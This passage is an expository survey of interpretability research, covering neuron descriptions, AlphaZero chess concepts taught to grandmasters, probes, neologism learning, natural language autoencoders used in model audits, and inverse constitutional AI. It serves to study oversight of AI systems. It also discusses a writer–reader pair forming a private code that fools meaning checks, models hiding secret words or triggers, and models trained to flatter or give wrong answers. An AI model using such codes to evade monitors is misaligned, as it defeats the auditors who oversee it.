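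Some neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Many neurons still fire on unrelated inputs, which is consistent with this finding because the finding concerns their effect on the output.

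Written descriptions of neurons also pass some predictive tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on the neurons of a newer Qwen model and describe each in a few words. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The test used random text for comparison, which is easier than telling apart two passages on nearly the same subject. They also report that some neurons are polysemantic.

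Others doubt how much these results show. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

Even if every neuron had a short description, the description of what they do together could be very long. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each word fragment to keep its predictions almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest to about 286,000 in the largest. At ten words per neuron, listing what each of those 286,000 responds to would take almost three million words for a single word fragment. That list would leave out how the neurons affect one another, which is where we would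 expect to find a goal.

When developers adapt an existing model by training it further, an auditor may not need to read every neuron's description. The auditor can compare each neuron before and after the training and read only the descriptions of those that changed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that such comparisons helped uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

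## Chess concepts found in AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Mu and Andreas started with a list of human concepts and looked for the combination that best fitted each neuron. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters.

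AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its goal is easy to state in English as winning or, failing that, drawing, so anything alien about AlphaZero would have to lie in the concepts it uses to pursue that goal. Many of these concepts are familiar. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activity.

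### A concept as a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network suggests moves in a position and estimates who is winning, and the search then follows the promising moves further ahead. In layer 19, one of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched for concepts, the network's activity is a list of 16,384 numbers, one per neuron. A direction assigns a weight to each neuron. The score for how strongly a direction is present in a position is the sum of each neuron's activity multiplied by its weight.

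Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction of this kind. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that it could miss concepts with a more complicated encoding. Their search works roughly like this:

1. Take a position in which two versions of AlphaZero disagree about the best move. The versions are 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the weaker.
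2. Run the search and record the line of play that AlphaZero prefers, along with inferior lines that branch off at the first move, the second move and so on.
3. Look for directions that score higher at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the inferior ones. If the purpose of the plan is to prevent something, look for directions that score lower.
4. Of the directions that pass, keep the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs. This tends to set most of the weights to zero.

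A direction found this way may fit only the position it came from, or may represent a concept players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

### Teaching another network first

Schut and colleagues first filtered the directions by teachability. For each direction, they collected other positions in which it separates the preferred line from the inferior ones. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

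Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples helped as much as 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training.

This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, though some of those may have been teachable. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to how they chose the student, which had to be bad at the positions to begin with. Many of the rejected directions may therefore have been concepts that weaker versions had already learned.

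The test resembles Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's proposal to measure ease of learning instead of description length. But the student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, with the same design as its teacher and much of the same training. A concept that the student learns from a few examples has a short description relative to that earlier version, but people might still need a very long one.

### Rebuilding a direction from human games

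The second filter is a novelty score. Schut and colleagues ran the network on positions from grandmasters' games and recorded its activity. From these records they extracted a set of basic patterns, which can be added together in different amounts to reproduce all the recorded activity. They did the same with positions from AlphaZero's own games. Then they tried to rebuild each candidate direction from k patterns of one kind, and again from k patterns of the other:

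novelty = error with k human-game patterns − error with k AlphaZero-game patterns

The error is the squared distance between the direction and its best reconstruction. Schut and colleagues kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining directions. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

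The novelty score is in effect a measure of description length. Each reconstruction is a two-part code. The first part is k numbers that set how much of each pattern to use, and the second is the residual error. Because k is the same for human games and AlphaZero's games, the first parts are about the same length, and the comparison depends on the residuals. In the earlier notation, the score measures whether K(concept | human games) is larger than K(concept | AlphaZero's games).

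Suppose, with invented figures, that the error is 0.30 with the human patterns and 0.20 with AlphaZero's. If the residual looks like random noise spread over all 16,384 numbers, recording it to a fixed, fine precision takes this many more bits with the human patterns:

(16,384 ÷ 2) × log₂(0.30 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 4,800 bits

The novelty score doesn't match description length exactly, because the score depends on the difference between the errors, while the number of bits depends on their ratio. Errors of 0.11 and 0.01 would also give a score of 0.10, but the description lengths would differ by about 28,000 bits.

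Schut and colleagues also counted the independent patterns that each kind of game produces in layer 19, a number called the rank. From 17,184 positions of each kind, they found 8,269 patterns for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. AlphaZero's games therefore contain at least 412 independent patterns that no combination of the human ones can reproduce. These patterns are inexpressible in a vocabulary that only allows adding human patterns together, but a person or the next layer of a network can do more with the same patterns than add them.

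The gap might exist only because AlphaZero's games contain a greater variety of positions. Schut and colleagues argue against this because the raw board descriptions have almost the same rank for human games (730) as for AlphaZero's (728). But this rank mostly reflects which pieces have stood on which squares, and two collections of games could match in that respect while differing in how the pieces combine. Comparing two separate samples of human games would show how much of the gap could be chance.

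A larger problem is that the score takes its human vocabulary from AlphaZero's own encoding of positions that people have reached, although Schut and colleagues define that vocabulary broadly as people's concepts and knowledge, and the abilities that come with them. A feature that no player has ever noticed therefore counts as human if AlphaZero responds to it and it occurs in grandmasters' games. The painting robot would have the same problem. If the owner recorded its circuits while showing it the objects in the farmhouse, the "human" vocabulary would include ultraviolet brightness. The score can also err the other way, because an idea that players understand well but rarely get to use would look new.

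### Four world champions

The grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Reported gain, in percentage points |
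|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

Based on the counts, the fourth grandmaster gained 9 percentage points. A gain of 6 would be right if the score were 7 of 16. Together, the four grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent.

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because with 8 concepts up, 2 down and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be less than about 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker evidence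 than a standard error of 0.12 would give.

The grandmasters also had no control group. Schut and colleagues trained some of the student networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The grandmasters may have scored better because the new puzzles were easier, although the split between old and new was random, or because they learned something general, such as to distrust the natural move when a puzzle comes from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues raise this second possibility, but reply that top players look for non-obvious ideas anyway, so such a hint should affect them less than it would affect weaker players.

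That is reasonable, but an experiment could check it. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so each could also have tried puzzles for a colleague's concepts. If they had improved just as much on those, they would have learned AlphaZero's style in general from the lessons.

The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), gave the same four percentages. The journal version adds warnings about the small sample and the possible hint, and says the results should count only as a "proof of concept". The study is hard to repeat because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, but *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the approach to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart.

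### Learning a concept without a definition

The grandmasters had only examples to learn from. Nobody gave them a definition of any concept, or even told them which puzzles belonged together.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, and retreats it to e3 only after Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. This seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's king more exposed, because the pawn is now on h6. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice right in front of its own king.

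The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by placing the pieces better. That description would fit much strong chess, and they warn that it may not capture the concept fully. If the improvement was real, the grandmaster learned something that nobody could yet put into words, much as people learn what "kind" means from examples.

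It may still be possible to put the concept into words. According to *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025), the existing vocabulary of chess is at least roughly sufficient for any single position, whereas a single problem in mathematics can require a concept that doesn't exist yet. The two puzzles fit this view, since every step in them can be explained in ordinary chess terms, but whatever they have in common has no name. An auditor who wrote down the explanations would have a list with one entry per puzzle. That list could again be either a plain disjunction or a sign of a missing word.

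Schut and colleagues concede that the common element is not immediately clear. They looked for it by linking the direction to concepts people had already labelled, and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces.

A more direct test would be to ask people whether the concept is present. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes this for superhuman chess concepts. After the lesson, the learner sees new positions and predicts where the concept applies. The grandmasters instead had to find AlphaZero's move, which they might do without understanding the concept or fail to do even if they understood it.

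None of these concepts would count as alien under the definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which reserves the term for machine concepts that people could not understand with any amount of effort or explanation. The study was unlikely to find alien concepts, because it kept only concepts that a learner could pick up from examples. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may be a better place to look for them. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) gives it as an example of a machine discovery that people can't learn, because its success has not yet led to new human intuitions about how proteins fold.

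Machines may eventually write the definitions that these chess concepts lack. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that superhuman game-playing models can now explain their moves in English. We could test such an explanation by giving it to players who haven't seen the examples and checking whether they solve more of the puzzles.

### Do later layers use alien concepts?

A second chess study seems to show human concepts disappearing inside a network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers used positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, to train probes for several of the network's 18 layers. Probes are simple classifiers that predict from the network's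 activity whether a concept is present.

The probes were right up to 85 per cent of the time in the early layers, but by layer 15 their accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Recording each label takes 1 bit without a probe. A probe that is right 85 per cent of the time reduces this by about 0.39 bits, and one that is right 65 per cent of the time reduces it by only 0.07. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

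The decline could also mean that the network still uses human concepts but encodes them differently or in another place. The network receives a position as 79 symbols, the last of which represents the move being evaluated. Two of the three kinds of probe use only the activity at that last symbol. Near the end of the network, that activity mainly represents how good the move is. By then, the knight outpost may already have affected the evaluation, or information about it may still be present at the other symbols.

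The third kind of probe uses all 79 symbols, but it combines them with a single set of weights before classifying, which could easily obscure a detail about one square. It also did worse than the other two overall (63 per cent for queenside pawn advances, against 77 and 83), so its failure in the later layers is weak evidence.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. For knight outposts, the best probe's accuracy fell from 84 to 72 per cent. They attribute the drop to the network having memorised standard patterns, but these probes had been trained only on standard chess, so they may themselves have learned something specific to it. Accuracy rose back to 82 per cent when the training and test positions included both kinds of chess.

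Not every chess network shows the same decline. In the preprint by Schut and colleagues, directions for human strategic concepts from the same collection of test positions still held about 92 per cent of the time in AlphaZero's layer 19.

A falling score for six human concepts also doesn't show what has replaced them. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the activity of Leela Chess Zero into separate features and checked some of them against written rules. One feature in layer 14 marks the destination square of the move the network rates highest. The rule was correct for 99 per cent of the feature's activations, and the feature marked 79 per cent of such squares. Other features in that layer respond to positions that the network evaluates as nearly won or nearly lost. "Where the piece should go" and "White is winning"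 are human concepts too, but they weren't among the six that Lomasov and colleagues tested. Lin and colleagues chose features they could interpret, so their list doesn't show how many others have no name.

For now, a changed encoding explains the decline at least as well as alien concepts do. To decide between these explanations, researchers could probe each of the 79 symbols separately, or break the later layers into features and count how many no one can describe.

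Even a successful probe shows only that a network contains the information, not that it uses it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating, including their mistakes. They chose positions where the network blunders when imitating weak players and finds the best move when imitating strong ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were right about 96 per cent of the time at every rating, so an auditor who relied on them would have reported the same result for weak and strong players. When imitating players rated below 1200, Maia-2 chose the best move in only 14 per cent of these positions. The researchers then retrained only the final output layer, leaving everything the probes read unchanged, and the figure rose to 83 per cent.

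## Putting a language model's internal states into words

A probe can only test for concepts that someone has already named. When a concept inside a model has no name, researchers can coin a word for it or describe it at greater length in existing words. They have tried both with language models, which can write some of the descriptions themselves.

### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for coining words. Their premise is that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, so a model's concept of good code probably differs from ours even where the two seem to match. A familiar label hides the difference. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would have given its concept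 a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

Despite its title, the paper grants that any machine concept may have a description in ordinary language, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. Its objection is that relying on such descriptions is impractical. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is the missing-word reading of "alien", in which a concept is alien because we have no word for it. Repeated use of a new word makes up for the effort of defining it.

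A language model represents each word or word fragment (a token) by a list of numbers called an embedding. To teach a model a new word, they do the following:

1. Add the word to the vocabulary, with an embedding of its own.
2. Write requests that contain the word, and pair each with one response that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the responses that show the concept. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

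One experiment trained a replacement for the word "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Google's Gemma model never met the limits when asked in ordinary English, but it met them much more often with the new word.

Another new word stood for diversity. To test it, Gemma had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69 per cent of the time, but Gemma strongly favours 5 and 7, so it succeeds only about 20 per cent of the time even with 100 tries. Its guesses varied far more when the request included the new word.

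Both words convey a human concept to the model. To capture one of the model's own concepts, the researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word for "good" on the ones it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for a recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often among the answers it had scored lowest. The researchers learned something about Gemma's standards, but they had to read the answers to do so, because the word referred to Gemma's concept without explaining it.

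### Asking the model what the word means

In the follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked the model for that explanation. They trained Gemma-3-4B on new words for seven kinds of answer. They then asked it for synonyms of each word and posed twelve open questions, such as what kind of responses the word describes. Another model condensed the replies into a single instruction.

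To test an explanation, the researchers substituted it for the new word and measured how far Gemma's answers moved from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. In the table, 0 per cent means no change and 100 per cent means the answers matched the examples on average.

| Kind of answer | New word | Long explanation | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
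| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The first synonym that Gemma offered averaged only 25 per cent. The averages for the new word and the long explanation include some scores above 100 per cent. Capping these at 100 lowers the averages to 90 and 78 per cent respectively. Even then, a paragraph of English has most of the new word's effect, which a single existing word usually does not.

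All seven concepts had short English descriptions from the start, because the researchers had produced the training examples by giving another model plain instructions such as "flatter the user". The shortfalls are therefore not evidence of inexpressible concepts. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the explanation for answers full of "like" failed because Gemma used "like" heavily in its replies to the questions, and the summary repeated this habit instead of describing it.

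The explanation for wrong answers succeeded, but it reads like a disjunction describing an alien concept. It specifies a tone that is either overenthusiastic and confused or unhelpful and brief, along with random words, strings of characters, cut-off sentences or misspellings, but it doesn't include a plain instruction to give wrong answers. An auditor who had only this explanation might conclude that the concept was bizarre, even though the words "wrong answers" would have described it.

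Some synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, work on models but make little sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median response from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, shrank from 37 sentences to 4. Because the substitution test uses a model as the reader, an explanation can pass it even if a human reader learns nothing from it.

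The concept closest to an unfamiliar one was "answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer". After training on a word for it, Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when it had only five examples in its prompt. We can state this concept in a sentence, but only by referring to Gemini, which doesn't tell us what the answers have in common.

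### Rebuilding a state from its description

The alternative is to keep the existing vocabulary and write longer descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to write and score such descriptions.

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models trained to put one such list into words. One model, the writer, turns the numbers into a few short paragraphs of English. The other, the reader, tries to rebuild the numbers from only those paragraphs. Both start as copies of the model under study. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the reader is necessary because nobody knows what the numbers mean, so nobody can check a description of them directly.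 Comparing the rebuilt numbers with the originals provides an indirect check.

The score is the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (reader's average squared error) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reader that does no better than the mean scores 0.

Rebuilding an internal state from a written description of it is the most direct test of expressibility so far. As in a two-part code, the text is the description and the rebuilding error is the residual. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that the score indicates how much of a state the text preserves. The text can use all of English, whereas Mu and Andreas had to build their formulas from 1,105 labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws a similar contrast with sparse autoencoders, which learn their own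 dictionary of features that people then have to label.

Training has two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The writer and the reader learn to imitate these guesses, which typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Then the two train together, and the writer earns a reward when the reader's reconstruction is close. This raised the score to 0.6–0.8 for the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, which wrote texts of under 500 tokens.

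Anthropic's method reached 0.75 for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* that the released writers' texts average 130 tokens, with a maximum of 150. Each Qwen state has 3,584 numbers. If these varied independently and by equal amounts, cutting the squared error to a quarter would take one bit per number, or 3,584 bits. But 150 tokens from a vocabulary of about 152,000 can carry at most about 2,600 bits. The states must therefore have a good deal of structure, and the text captures a large part of it.

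The unexplained quarter could contain something that no English text expresses, but it could also be noise, detail that wouldn't fit into 150 tokens, or a result of training the writer too little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the score kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the unexplained share at any one point is not a fixed limit. They still worry that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to state it even though other methods can detect it.

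### Most of the score from one paragraph

We expect longer texts to score better, and the score did fall substantially when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compressed the explanations to two or three sentences. But which sentences remain also matters a great deal. The open-model texts usually have three paragraphs, and the last is about the token the model has just read. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that deleting the first two paragraphs does little harm, while deleting the last does much more.

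*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a related experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, in which an NLA that started from only the last paragraph of each of Claude's guesses reached 0.67, compared with 0.70 for one that started from the full guesses. The importance of the last paragraph may depend on the task, since *NLA thought anchors* finds that the first sentence matters most when a model is working towards an answer.

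A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the text contains 70 per cent of what an auditor wants to know, because the auditor can already see the latest token in the transcript. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the rebuilding score continued to improve over 500 rounds of joint training. But after the first 100 rounds, the texts became worse at revealing which technique the model was using on a maths problem, or in which period someone had written a passage of prose.

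### A private code between writer and reader

A high score doesn't show that a state can be expressed in English unless the words have their English meanings. The writer and the reader train together, so they could develop a private code. In early experiments that didn't start from Claude's guesses, some writers began producing garbled text while the score went up.

To check whether the explanations contained a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reader. The score fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training, so little of the information depends on the exact choice or order of words.

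But these checks can't detect a code that changes what the words mean. Suppose the pair consistently used "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats. If "cat" were translated into French as "chat", the reader would still rebuild a state about dogs. Like the speakers of grue and bleen, the pair would communicate perfectly, but an outsider who assumed ordinary English would misunderstand them.

The experiments in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggest that something like this can happen. The researchers asked Claude to write false descriptions of the snippets, trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) starting from those descriptions, and compared it with an NLA that had a normal start. Claude then judged how many of the claims in each NLA's texts were true of the snippet.

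| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before joint training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before joint training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start rebuilt the states almost as well as the normal one, although over 99 per cent of its claims were false. This has two likely explanations. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the latest token correctly, and that token may account for most of the score. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the snippet's content in a way the reader can learn to decode, which would be the worrying kind of private code.

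Joint training removes material that doesn't help the reader. In another version, every initial description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. But a false statement that helps the reader earns the same reward as a true one. The share of the normal NLA's claims that were true fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during joint training.

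Editing the text is a better check on its meaning than paraphrasing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the writer's description of Claude's internal state mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrot". They had the reader turn both versions into numbers and added the difference to Claude's internal state. About half the time, Claude rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. In a second test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of a task that rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave odd numbers much more often. These edits probably would not have had those effects if the writer and reader used the words in a private sense.

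Researchers could also check this by pairing the writer from one training run with the reader from another. If the two runs started from accurate but differently worded descriptions, they would be unlikely to share a private code, so a high score would be good evidence that the text means what it appears to mean.

### Content the writer made up

Even without a code, the writer can add plausible details from its own expectations. Given a passage on Korean history, the Opus 4.6 writer named a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. Its claims about a text's theme were true 64 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent for claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because those claims are more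 often true. Deleting a true claim tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

A true claim about a model's internal state may still be a guess. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many tests of methods for describing these states can be solved from the transcript alone, and that the descriptions often contain the describer's own knowledge instead of information from the model under study. A fair test must depend on information that is in the model but not in the text.

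Torrielli and colleagues used models that had been trained, by a method from earlier research, to hint at a secret word without saying it. Each of four base models had three versions, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". All three versions received the same prompt, which contained none of these words. The writer produced the right word at 12 to 25 per cent of the positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. This difference must have come from the models' internal states, since the prompt was the same. The writers had trained only on the base models, which suggests that an auditor may not need a new writer for every modified copy.

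Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of a model's internal states can also contain information the model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a piece of prose and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen did better when given a few descriptions of its own internal states than when given the document itself.

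In a final 50 rounds of training, another model rewarded the writer for verifiably true claims and penalised false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, with little loss on most other tests. Applying the same reward throughout training, however, made the texts vague and full of hedges. Vague descriptions are more likely to be true, but they rule out fewer possibilities.

### From a state to a goal

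We can recognize a system's goal by what the system would do if circumstances changed, but a description of one internal state may not include that information. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they checked whether removing the square changed its answer, and whether a judge could tell from the writer's text that the square had misled it.

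The judge's accuracy didn't improve after the first 100 rounds of training, or with any of the changes that made the texts better in other ways. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the states may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done. They cite a separate study in which several methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how a change to the prompt would affect a model's behaviour. If that holds generally, an auditor could translate a state perfectly and still not know the goal behind it.

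*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a writer model can describe how a retrained model's internal states differ from the original's. The description is again scored by how well the difference can be rebuilt from it. For an auditor, a description of what the training changed could be shorter and more relevant than a description of everything the model represents.

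The method is also expensive, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every state in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors may not need to, because on three of the four datasets that Torrielli and colleagues studied, describing a well-chosen 5 per cent of positions was almost as likely to turn up a relevant explanation as describing all of them.

Anthropic already uses NLAs when it audits models before release. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what leads to its actions.

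## Preference data compressed into a few written principles

A record of choices can reveal more about a goal than a description of one internal state, because each choice shows part of how someone ranks the outcomes. Developers of language models collect thousands of these choices by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better, then train models on the results. Several groups have tried to replace these records with a few rules in English, and we can count how many of the recorded choices the rules correctly predict.

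### How a reward model learns

A reward model is a network that reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give the usual measure of its error on one pair of answers:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the reward model assigns the person's choice a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. Developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

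If we take the logarithm to base 2, the loss is the number of bits needed to record the person's choice once we know the scores. Recording the choice takes 0.18 bits if the chosen option scores 2 points higher than the other, 1 bit if they tie, and 3.1 bits if it scores 2 points lower. So training shortens the second part of a two-part code, the list of exceptions. The first part, the rule, consists of weights that nobody can read. No one has written down what the reward model has learned to favour, which is implicit in many thousands of judgements.

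### Working backwards to a constitution

In a method called Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and a model judges answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgements and try to recover a list:

1. Show a language model one pair of answers and the choice someone made. Ask for rules of at most ten words that might explain it. A second prompt asks for rules that favour bad answers, since one prompt rarely produced both kinds.
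2. Group the rules that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one rule from each group, at random.
4. Have a model apply each remaining rule to the training pairs. For each pair, the rule favours one answer or doesn't apply.
5. Discard rules that are wrong more often than right or that apply to less than 10 per cent of pairs. Keep the best of the rest, usually five.

To test the list, they give it to a language model judge and count how many of the original choices the judge reproduces. The baseline judge receives no principles and picks the better answer. In the table, the judge is GPT-3.5 Turbo for the invented tastes and GPT-4o for everything else.

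| Choices | Pairs in the test | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes, such as cats over dogs | 30, also used for training | 38% | 87% |
| AlpacaEval, a general set of human choices | 65 new | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval with every choice reversed | 65 new | 27% | 66% |
| The same, with a larger sample | 324 new | 34% | 61% |
| One user of the website Chatbot Arena | 12, also used for training | 83% | 93% |
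| Another user | 9, also used for training | 89% | 94% |
| People from one region in the PRISM dataset | 30, also used for training | 58% | 77% |
| People from another region | 80, also used for training | 57% | 61% |

The results for the two users are weak evidence. Agreement rose from ten of 12 choices to about 11, measured on the same choices that had suggested the principles. The reversed AlpacaEval choices are a better test, because the judge had to go against its own preferences on pairs it hadn't seen. Testing the principles in the fourth and fifth steps matters a great deal, because a language model can easily generate plausible reasons for a choice, and many of them are wrong. When Findeis and colleagues picked principles at random instead, accuracy on the reversed choices fell from 66 to 41 per cent.

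The reversed choices have a much shorter description than five principles. Findeis and colleagues also reversed the answers of the judge that was given no principles, and the result matched 72 per cent of the choices. "Pick the worse answer" is therefore a better rule than the five principles for a reader who already knows what people mean by a better answer.

### Counting the bits

A constitution and its errors form a two-part code. A bare record of N choices takes N bits, since either answer could have won. If a judge with the principles reproduces a share a of the choices, the record takes

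cost of the principles + N × H(a)

where H is the binary entropy, the average number of bits needed to mark one prediction as right or wrong:

H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

H falls from 1 at an accuracy of 50 per cent, where the principles save no bits, to 0 at 100 per cent. The unrounded accuracy on the original AlpacaEval choices was 68.5 per cent, which gives H = 0.90. Five principles of ten words each, at 10 bits a word, take 500 bits. The figures in the table hold only if the accuracy stays the same for larger records.

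| Number of choices | Bare record | Principles plus errors |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 bits | 558 bits |
| 648 | 648 bits | 1,082 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | about 9,490 bits |
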